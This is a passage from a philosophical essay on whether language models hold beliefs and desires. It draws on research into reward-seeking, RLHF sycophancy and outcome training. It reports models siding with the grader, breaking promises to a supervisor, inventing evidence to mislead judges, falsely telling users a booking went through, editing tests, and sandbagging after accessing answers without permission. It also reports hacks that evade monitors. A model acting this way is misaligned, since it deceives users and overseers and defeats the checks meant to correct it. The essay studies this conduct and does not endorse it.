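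The usual counterargument is that training selects for policies that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that evolution selected for spreading one's genes, yet that isn't what people mainly want. Training also selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a policy gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as much as getting reward.

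Turner's argument concerned policies that reinforcement learning adjusts directly, and he noted that he hadn't yet analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model. Such a model's training text includes a great deal about rewards, graders and AI systems that pursue high scores. The model may therefore already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and the training could reinforce them. Whether this happens is an empirical question.

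### Inferring a desire from a known belief

In a recent experiment on this question, researchers changed a model's beliefs and watched what it did. If we could make sure that Mellor's bareheaded woman expected rain, we would know that she wanted to get wet.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this with o3, an OpenAI model. They used four versions saved at different points in a long reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. To change what a version believed, they trained it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts describing what different parties prefer, including the grader, the automatic process that scores a model's work in training. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the model couldn't copy a response from them. Højmark and colleagues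 preferred this method to putting the claims in a prompt because a model may disbelieve a strange claim or recognise a test.

In early trials they changed beliefs about only one party, and the results were hard to interpret. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that European law required a certain coding style. It adopted the style because it inferred that the leadership would want to follow the law. So they put the parties in conflict. One copy of each version learned that the grader prefers a style f and that users, for instance, prefer its opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. The measure was then:

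$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want not-}f) \;-\; R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{users want } f)$$

R is the rate at which the copy uses style f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The growth was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. There was much less change in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later versions had merely absorbed the documents better, or had reasoned for longer and so recalled them more often, and found that neither explained the result.

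They then tried a choice that mattered more. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't complete its task without the tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other had learned the reverse. Different desires would lead to different patterns of behaviour:

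| What the model wants | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| To satisfy the grader | breaks promise | keeps promise |
| To satisfy the leadership | keeps promise | breaks promise |
| To complete the task | breaks promise | breaks promise |
| To be honest | keeps promise | keeps promise |

The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time in the first condition and 9 per cent in the second, which closely matches the top row. The early version's figures were 40 and 24 per cent, which don't match any row well. The late version had broken its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as in the first condition. So learning that the company's leaders demanded honesty made little difference, while learning that the grader rewarded honesty almost stopped it from lying. A second test,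 in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar pattern.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please one known party and then applied the method to them. It mostly identified the right party, although the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. They also tested a version that had learned to cheat by editing the tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On one coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for the cheating one. For another model, Kimi K2.5, similar training raised the gap only from 2 points to 15.

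This is the best evidence so far that a language model can have something that works like a desire. Changing what the late version believed about the grader changed its behaviour in the direction we would expect if it wanted to satisfy the grader. This was true of behaviours as different as punctuation and lying. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks, and OpenAI had not prepared these versions for public release.

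The experiment raises a further difficulty for success semantics because it takes the content of the new belief from the English wording of the documents. The model acquired that belief by predicting the documents' text, so one could say that the model represents only which behaviour such texts link with the word "grader", and that it wants to do whatever the texts link with that word. This reinterpretation is one of Papineau's systematic swaps, which no behaviour can rule out. The experiment can show that the two states work together as a belief and a desire do, and it narrows the pairs of contents they could have.

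The experiment also doesn't settle exactly what the late version wants. It might value the grader's approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid being changed by training, and Højmark and colleagues don't try to distinguish the two. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible.

One way to learn more is to apply Whyte's test and see whether success ever ends the motivation. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes giving models what they want when developers would give up little by doing so, partly in the hope that the models will then have less need to pursue it in unintended ways. If a model that had been gaming its grader stopped once it was sure of a high score, its motivation would resemble hunger much more than anything in a base model does.

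## Does training on human approval make true answers successful?

In preference training, a model's reward depends on a person's judgment of its answer. That person may know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, or that cool water is best for burns. If raters reward answers because they are true, an answer's success depends on the world as well as on text, whereas a prediction's success in pretraining depends only on text.

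### From paired answers to a trained model

Training on human approval starts with raters comparing answers. Suppose someone asks a chat model what causes stomach ulcers, and the model writes two answers. One says confidently that stress causes them, and the other says the cause is probably a bacterium or a painkiller such as aspirin, but that only tests could show which. Each rater picks the answer they think is better, and 60 per cent pick the false one.

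Developers usually turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It gives each answer a score r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer a to answer b depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Equal scores give an even chance. For the two answers about ulcers, the gap has to be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

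Raters can't judge every answer a model might write, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to score answers as the raters would. Its training data include the raters' choices but not which answers were true. The logarithmic scoring rule penalises its forecasts of those choices, and the average penalty is lowest when the forecasts match how often raters choose each answer. The reward model therefore learns to score the false answer about 0.41 higher than the true one.

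The chat model then writes answers for the reward model to score. Training raises the average score, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] \;-\; \lambda\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here π stands for the probabilities the model now gives to possible answers, and π₀ for those it started with. D is the same divergence that measured the cost of an inaccurate forecast, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give either answer about ulcers. If p is the new probability of the false answer and g is the reward gap, the quantity to maximise is, apart from a constant:

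$$g\,p \;-\; \lambda\left[\,p\ln\frac{p}{0.5} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.5}\right]$$

Its slope is zero when

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{g}{\lambda}$$

With λ at 0.1, the logarithm of the odds is ten times the gap. The raters' odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives the false answer about 98 per cent of the time. A base model that had learned to predict the raters' choices would have given it 60 per cent of the time.

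Engineers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse it using the general solution, in which Z makes the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}}{Z}$$

The result depends on the starting model as well as the reward. If the model gave the false answer 5 per cent of the time before training, the same training would raise this to 75 per cent. If it started at 0.1 per cent, training would raise this to about 5 per cent, so a model that almost always gives the true answer beforehand would still usually give it afterwards. Real training only approximates this solution, and some developers skip the reward model and train the chat model directly on the comparisons.

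### Truth or acceptance

We can apply the criterion by counting an answer as the action and the rater's approval as success, assuming for now that the model wants approval. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues suggests that reinforcement learning can produce roughly this desire. The condition that guarantees success is then that the rater will accept the answer. In 1975, almost any rater, including a conscientious doctor, would have accepted the claim that stress causes ulcers.

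Training on human approval still differs from training on prediction. A rater's reaction is an event in the world, so a state that tracks it is about more than words. But when the answer concerns ulcers, that state is about what raters think of the answer, and they may be wrong about ulcers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that human feedback can do more than this. They draw on theories in which a state gets its content from its causal links to what it is about and from a history of learning that gives it a function. Text supplies the causal links indirectly, just as most people can think about enriched uranium because others have told them about it. In their view, human feedback can supply the right function, which prediction alone doesn't.

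Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that preference training can give a model's states meaning, because developers often tell raters to judge answers by explicit norms, including honesty or truthfulness. The model's reward then depends partly on whether its statements match the facts. On their account, the model acquires the further function of producing true statements, and it misrepresents the world when it produces a false one. They take no position on whether models know or understand anything.

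Developers may instruct raters to reward true answers, but the training program receives only the raters' choices. A rater who sincerely tries to reward honesty may still believe that stress causes ulcers, and so choose a false answer. In response to a related worry, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a state can have the function of representing something and still often be wrong. A prey animal, for example, may take many harmless rustles for predators, since a false alarm harms it much less than a missed predator.

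But the alarm state persisted in such animals because it helped them survive when there really was a predator, and false alarms didn't help. In preference training, a false answer that the rater believes is rewarded as much as a true one, and training strengthens whatever produced it. A closer comparison would be a bird that gives an alarm call and eats the food the others leave behind when they flee. The bird gets the food whenever the others believe the call, whether or not there is a hawk.

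The argument works better where raters can tell what is true. If a specialist checks each claim against good sources and has enough time, they will reject false answers and approve true ones because they are true. A proponent of a theory based on functions can then say that training selected the model's states for getting the facts right. Success semantics is harder to satisfy, because acceptance still guarantees approval on its own, and Whyte's principle picks out the weakest condition that guarantees it. Truth and acceptance coincide on questions where raters never err, but they differ when checking is hard.

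### More convincing without being more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied two tasks whose outputs people find hard to check. One model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Another wrote programs for difficult coding problems.

Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they based the reward on passing the two simplest tests in the data set, because human judges in a pilot study typically wrote two or three simple tests.

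Real people then judged the results without knowing whether an output came from before or after training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Approval went up, but correctness hardly changed:

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs judged correct, before training | Wrong outputs judged correct, after training |
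|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Both question-answering models had invented evidence before this training, but afterwards the invented evidence was more believable and their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on tests. One program passed all four tests that a student wrote for it, but only 27 per cent of the full set. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not been careless.

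Wen and colleagues also repeated the training but rewarded the model for choosing the correct option or passing every test. Correctness improved, and people mistook wrong outputs for correct ones much less often than after training on approval. On the questions, the model's arguments were generally unconvincing even when it chose correctly, because only the choice had earned reward.

This comparison is good evidence for interpreting approval-trained states as being about acceptance. The two kinds of training started from the same models but differed in what counted as success, and they reinforced different skills. When an approval-trained model backs a wrong answer with an invented statistic, it succeeds if the reader believes it. The models had been trained only with a reward model or a pair of tests, never with these readers, so at least some of what they learned about being convincing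 applied to people in general. However, the models were small by present standards, and larger ones may be right more often to begin with.

### Ratings from users

Users' ratings are cheap to collect, but users are often in a worse position to judge than paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chat model on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

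In one setting, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking software returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the problem, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. They gave their ratings before a real traveller would have found out, so training treated "your flight is booked" as a success whether or not there was a booking.

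In another setting, which resembled therapy, Williams and colleagues had as few as 2 per cent of users reward encouragement of harmful behaviour, and gave those users traits such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. The model must have had some state that distinguished the two groups, and according to success semantics this state is about what a user will approve of. The state was also accurate, since it helped the model obtain approval.

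Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to fix the problem, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the chat model began talking users out of their trips instead of lying to them. All of these users were language models instructed on what to reward, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the set-ups are unrealistic. The experiment shows how training on such ratings affects a model, but not how many real people would give them.

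Real ratings contributed to a failure at OpenAI. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers to too much focus on short-term feedback.

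OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believed that its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because its evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked it.

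Such a trial was unlikely to reveal the fault, because it measured success by the approval that the new reward had encouraged. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including the model's memory of past conversations, so nobody can tell from this case how much harm the ratings alone did.

### How much sycophancy comes from approval?

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. Researchers commonly blame preference training for it, and the worked example shows how even a slight preference for agreement could grow into a strong habit. The example's 60 per cent is also realistic. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how much answers agreed with the user in three collections of human comparisons. Excluding ties, their figures imply that raters preferred the more agreeable answer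 about 59 per cent of the time in two of the collections and 52 per cent in the third.

Many of these users were right, however, and agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, voters in Chatbot Arena preferred the more agreeable answer 23 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. For such claims in Community Alignment, a collection built with raters from five countries to study differences in values, raters preferred the less agreeable answer by 2 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the measured preference depends partly on who the raters are and what they are asked to do. This partly supports Coelho Mollo and Millière, because it means that developers can bring approval closer to the truth by choosing raters and instructions well.

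The reward doesn't always favour agreement either. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When they generated several replies and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others. Keeping the highest-scoring reply, which can turn a small bias into a near-certainty, can therefore also strengthen honest correction.

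This may help to explain why preference training adds less sycophancy than people often assume. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly documented models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. In all nine combinations of model and measure, the score before preference training was at least 92 per cent of the score after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

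Much of the increase came earlier, when the models learned from sample conversations. Scores on a measure of how far a model protects the user's self-image rose from 41–53 per cent in the base models to 75–84 per cent. Approval may still have contributed indirectly, since people choose the sample conversations and existing chatbots sometimes write them.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, by Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), separates two behaviours that such scores can mix together. In one test, a sentence before a multiple-choice question claimed that a certain answer was correct. Every base model already leaned towards the claimed answer, and more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. A desire to please is not needed to explain this, because writers of ordinary text often go on to endorse the answer a professor gives.

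In the other test, the user objected to the model's answer without giving a reason. Base models mostly kept their answers, but every model trained further abandoned correct answers more often than its base model did. When the objection named another option, most of these models gave up answers they had strongly favoured almost as readily as answers they had barely favoured. Someone who cared only about being right would change their answer more readily when they were less sure. The pattern fits success as acceptance much better, though Yao and colleagues attribute it to the later stages of training as a whole, not to preference training in particular.

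### Rating an answer after seeing what it led to

A model can become less truthful without losing track of the facts. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chat models that acted as shop assistants, after training that rewarded them for satisfying simulated customers. The title follows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. The researchers varied what an assistant knew about a feature the customer wanted, and counted how often it claimed that the product had that feature:

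| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the facts still affected the models' claims, but much less than before. Liang and colleagues also asked the models multiple-choice questions about the feature and derived an estimate from the probabilities of their answers. These estimates changed less than the claims did. The correlation between estimate and claim weakened, and the score on the researchers' index of indifference, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.285.

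This evidence suggests that the assistants kept information about the product but used it less when talking to customers. It doesn't prove that they lied, or that they believed one thing and said another, because token probabilities are an uncertain guide to credence. Training had rewarded them little for using that information, since good news pleases a customer straight away.

Developers can change the delay between a claim and its consequences. In Liang, Hu and colleagues' *RLHS* (2025), an earlier paper by much the same team, simulated customers chose a product and then found out whether it met their needs before they rated the assistant. The researchers scored each purchase −1 if the product lacked what the customer required and up to 1 if it was suitable, with the cheapest suitable product scoring highest. Buying nothing scored 0.

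Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction, but the average value of the purchases fell below zero. Training on ratings given after the outcome raised both. When a customer asked for an 8K television and the shop had none, the model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two sets had 8K resolution, while the model trained on delayed ratings said that none did.

Delaying ratings until the customer knows the outcome changes the condition for success. If a customer wants 8K and buys a television because the assistant says it has 8K, the assistant earns a good rating only if the claim is true, however persuasive it was. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, a simulation reported the outcome, so strictly the claim had to match the simulated shop's records. With real purchases, it would have to match the television itself.

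## Does training on checkable outcomes bring a model closer to belief?

Outcome training replaces the human rater with an automatic check, so persuasive writing doesn't affect the result. A false claim that most raters would accept earns no reward if it leads to a wrong answer or a broken program.

### How a check trains a model

Suppose the task is to repair a small program. The model makes four separate attempts, and one of them passes the tests. That attempt gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. A widely used method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, then compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of the group to calculate its advantage, A:

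$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The mean reward here is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The attempt that passed therefore has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the passing attempt more probable and those of the failures less probable, in proportion to these numbers. If three of the four attempts had passed, each pass would have had an advantage of only about 0.58, so a rare success changes the model more than a routine one. If all four had passed, or all four had failed, no attempt would have differed from the average, and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

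The method reinforces everything in a passing attempt, including a wrong guess about a file that the model later corrected. Over many groups, a habit spreads if it appears more often in passing attempts than in failed ones. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that the same holds for features, or patterns of activation, inside a model as it trained on school mathematics with a reward that depended only on correct answers. The Price equation, which biologists use to relate the spread of a trait to reproductive success, accurately described how the features changed. According to this equation, a feature can spread because it accompanies success, even if it contributes nothing to it. We therefore can't infer a state's content from the fact that training made it more common.

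### From answers to actions

In a mathematics problem, the model's only action is to write an answer, and the check compares that answer with a key. If the key is wrong, the model succeeds by matching the mistake. The key is usually right, so success tracks truth much more closely than a rater's approval does, but it is still a match between two pieces of text.

An agent's task has more steps, and the result of each step affects what the model does next. Unlike Shanahan's simple chatbot, an agent can check whether the pot is full.

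A small experiment shows what outcome training changes when actions have results. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained language models from scratch on nine million text games. In one of them, the player has to open a locked chest and has a key and a hammer. Normally the key works four times in five, and the hammer does nothing. But in 5 per cent of games the lock has changed, so that the key never works and the hammer always does. After k failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is:

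$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

This gives 21 per cent after one failure and 57 per cent after two. If the player has one try left, the hammer will work with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π). The hammer is the better choice once π is above about 0.44, which happens after two failures.

The training games came from a scripted player that switched to the hammer with probability exactly π. The base models reproduced this, giving the hammer a probability of 22 per cent after one failure and 56 per cent after two. These numbers match how often the player switched in the training text, which is what a predictor needs to get right, though they also look like good credences about the lock.

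After outcome training, the figures were 10 and 77 per cent. Because the reward depended on opening the chest, the models had moved away from the correct probabilities and towards the better choice in each case. On new problems, training closed 74 to 95 per cent of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible policy.

Before this training, a model's state after two failures helped it predict another player's move, and the prediction could succeed whether or not the lock had changed. After training, the same state leads the model to pick up the hammer, which works only if the lock has changed. By Whyte's principle, the state used to be about what players do and is now about the lock. Papineau limits the principle to full belief and would object that the model is far from certain.

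### A coding agent with several tasks

The chest game has a single goal, so it can fix content only coarsely. A coding agent has many. Suppose a program for an online shop contains a function that calculates a customer's average order. For a customer with no orders, the input is an empty list, and the function returns nothing, not even a zero. An agent reads the file and enters a state, N, that we would ordinarily call the belief that this function returns nothing for empty input. Three people then ask for different things:

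- One wants to repair a page that breaks for new customers. The agent adds a line that shows "no orders yet" whenever the function returns nothing.
- Another wants a test that will give a warning if anyone changes how the function treats empty lists. The agent writes a test that expects nothing.
- The third wants to know how many customers have never bought anything. The agent counts those for whom the function returns nothing.

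If the agent did only the first task, N might be about what the page's tests accept. That reading would guarantee success with the page but wouldn't explain why the warning test works or why the count is right. The fact that the function returns nothing for empty input guarantees success in all three tasks.

This is much closer to Ramsey's chicken than next-token prediction is. Avoiding the caterpillars is useful to the chicken if and only if they are poisonous. Likewise, the agent's new line is useful if and only if the function returns nothing. If the function returned zero, the line would never take effect and the page would tell new customers that their average order was zero. The state W, which helped a base model predict advice about burns, failed this test in both directions. Giving the model more kinds of text to predict would not have helped, because success would still have depended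 on what writers wrote next. Here a computer runs the function, and the result doesn't depend on what anyone has written about the function.

But the chicken had already suffered from caterpillars of that sort, whereas the agent has probably never seen this function before. N lasts only from when the agent reads the file until the session ends. Training reinforced a general way of forming states like N and acting on them, rather than N itself. This fits fairly well with Ramsey's description of general beliefs as habits of forming particular beliefs when cases arise.

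The example assumes that the same state guides all three tasks, and an intervention could test this. Researchers would first train a probe on many files to detect, from the activations, whether a function returns nothing or zero for an empty list. After the agent had read the shop's file, they would leave the file unchanged but edit the agent's activations until the probe indicated "zero". They would have to edit every place where the model had stored the information, because a transformer can use earlier parts of its input.

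If N is the belief we took it for, the agent should now make a page that checks for a zero, write a test that expects a zero and count the zeros. All three should fail, as they would if the agent had a false belief. If only the page changed, the tasks would depend on separate mechanisms, and N's content would be vaguer. Random edits of the same size shouldn't produce this pattern. Finally, the researchers would let the agent run the function on an empty list. If the agent treats N as answerable to the facts, it should notice the real result and correct its work.

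### New abilities or sharper ones?

Researchers disagree about how much outcome training adds to what a base model can already do. They often measure this by the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem on 2 per cent of its attempts has a 92 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts. Suppose a base model has this 2 per cent success rate on each of two problems, and training raises the rate to 90 per cent on one and lowers it to zero on the other. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2 to 45 per cent, but the share of problems it can be expected to solve within 128 attempts falls from 92 to about 50 per cent.

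Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in open models with up to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that outcome training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce. By contrast, learning from text written by a stronger model could add new kinds of solution.

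*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) confirmed the result on two smaller models, but later work has weakened the conclusion. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had failed to solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but the total did not show these gains because even more problems stopped being solvable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves a model's simpler skills until it can combine them into solutions that the base model never produced. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), it remains unclear whether training can also teach wholly new skills.

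The amount of training matters too. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made the switch to the hammer rarer in the text their models learned from. When the switch appeared in at most one in 232 of the decisions that followed two failures, none of 90 training runs learned it. Training made the switch less likely, since it kept rewarding the key. They then gave models at the one-in-232 level four or eight times as much training, and 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. At that level, the earlier failures were due to too little training rather than a limit on what outcome training can discover. Yue and colleagues studied the methods of early 2025, mostly on tasks with a single answer, and suggested trying longer training and more interaction with an environment.

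Success semantics doesn't require outcome training to create new states. If Ruth had read about the bridge in an old guidebook, her state would still be a belief about the bridge once she steered by it. Similarly, a state that arose because it helped to predict text can acquire new content when it starts to guide actions. The dispute matters more for theories that define content by a history of selection, because on those theories the state gains the new content only if training favoured it for its new role.

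### Passing the check without doing the task

Training rewards a program that passes every test, even when the program is wrong. Developers call this reward hacking. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines it as scoring highly on a task without solving it in the intended way. The paper notes that the reports published with recent leading models describe such behaviour, and that the hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved.

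Even in mathematics, a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In their 2025 study, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard competition problems, which a model answered correctly in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. The trained model had answered six of them correctly, but for two of the six, none of its attempts combined the right answer with valid reasoning. Training that rewarded only the final answer would have reinforced the faulty attempts as strongly as the sound ones.

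Other cases are more deliberate. Højmark and colleagues give examples from versions of o3 partway through the training run they studied. In one, a user asked for an odd number, but accompanying data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, so the model gave an even number. In another, a model found a file named grader.py that checked for a certain pattern of code, and it added the pattern to a program that had no use for it. They picked these transcripts because they were striking, but in tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two versions of the model took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of cases. They also cite Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, which describes a model that gained access to the correct answers without permission, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

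So the weakest condition that guarantees success in outcome training is that the attempt passes the check. This affects some of a model's states more than others. For example, one state might make the agent stop working on a repair and submit it. Its content is closer to "this will pass" than to "the program now works", because in training it led to success whenever the program passed. It resembles the states of models trained on human approval, except that an automatic judge replaces the person.

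N is different because the agent needs N to be accurate even when cheating. An agent that tries to cheat by editing a test file will fail if it is wrong about where the file is or what it contains. Burglars have beliefs about locks, just as locksmiths do. So although reward hacking is good evidence that a model's aim isn't what the developers intended, it is weak evidence that the model lacks beliefs about files and functions.

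Developers try to prevent hacking by adding a monitor that penalises it, but Hu and colleagues warn that models can learn to hack in ways the monitor misses. They instead confined what a model learned from detected hacks to a separate set of weights, then deleted those weights after training. In small models, this removed even hacks the monitor couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task. This suggests that a model's ability to do a task can be at least partly separate from its tendency to cheat at it.

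### Does varied training favour the facts or the grader?

Training on a wide range of tasks might make cheating less worthwhile, since a trick that fools one check will often fail on the next, but it might also encourage a more general pursuit of reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as working out what will earn reward and doing that.

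Simple arithmetic shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. With ten kinds, a trick that works on only one has 1,000 chances to earn reward. With a thousand kinds, it has ten. A strategy that works on all of them has 10,000 chances either way. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model in which reasoning about reward starts out very rare but comes to dominate if there is enough variety. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety it needs.

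Finding out the facts is also a strategy that works across environments. An agent that runs a function before relying on it will do better on almost any coding task, whether it cares about the user or the grader. Varied training should therefore strengthen states like N for the same reason it may strengthen reward-seeking. It would also widen the range of tasks each state is used for, which makes the state's content more exact. The two strategies lead to different actions only where the check doesn't match the task.

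It is still uncertain how often training produces reward-seekers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method of Højmark and colleagues to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after outcome training, and did not find the effect. The two results are compatible, since Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, but together they suggest that outcome training doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.

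### Facts that no outcome has tested

Agents now do a lot of real software work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its coding agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone.

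An agent could hardly complete half a day's work on unfamiliar code if its states about that code were mostly wrong. Failures are harder to interpret, since an agent may, for example, have a false belief or lack the skill to use a true one.

All this evidence concerns the files and programs an agent is working with, but most of a model's factual states come from pretraining, including whatever it has stored about Canberra, burns and Balzac's wedding. Outcome training concentrates on mathematics and software, where results are easy to check automatically, so probably few attempts passed because the model was right about Balzac.

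These states can still have content without being tested. Whyte's principle covers desires the believer never has, and people hold many beliefs they have never acted on. If someone asked an agent to book a flight to the capital of Australia, it would presumably look for flights to Canberra, and the booking would succeed because Canberra is the capital. The state behind that search would then have the same claim to be a belief as N does, even though no training task had involved Canberra.

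This defence works only if outcome training produces a general habit of acting on stored information that extends to facts the training never touched. There is a little evidence that habits can spread this way. In runs of the chest experiment where the model learned to switch tools, it usually learned to do so for all nine rules that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tested. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during training, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. But the nine rules were nearly identical puzzles, and very different from questions about the causes of ulcers.

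Stored facts may also keep the role that pretraining gave them. Suppose a model learned mainly from old textbooks and has a state that makes it write that stress causes ulcers. The state is an accurate guide to what those textbooks contain. But if an agent used it to choose which tests a patient should have, the choice would fail, and success semantics would count the state as a false belief about ulcers. Whether it is a false belief about ulcers or an accurate guide to the textbooks depends on whether it would guide such a choice or only the wording of an answer. Outcome training on software gives a model little practice in choosing medical tests, and most people who ask a chatbot about ulcers want an answer in words, which they then act on themselves.

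## What does conversation add, and can users' success count as the model's own?

When people act on a chatbot's answer, they often get what they want because the answer was true. Using a chat model adds three things that a finished training text can't provide. Someone may act on what the model writes, the same person may write back to correct it, and the company may keep or replace the model depending on whether people continue to use it. Any of these might connect the model's states with success in the world.

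We can call a success "borrowed" when a person achieves it by acting on a model's answer and we credit it to the model's states. Crediting the model this way is attractive because users want to catch trains and cure illnesses, and have little interest in which words are likely to come next.

### Catching the last train

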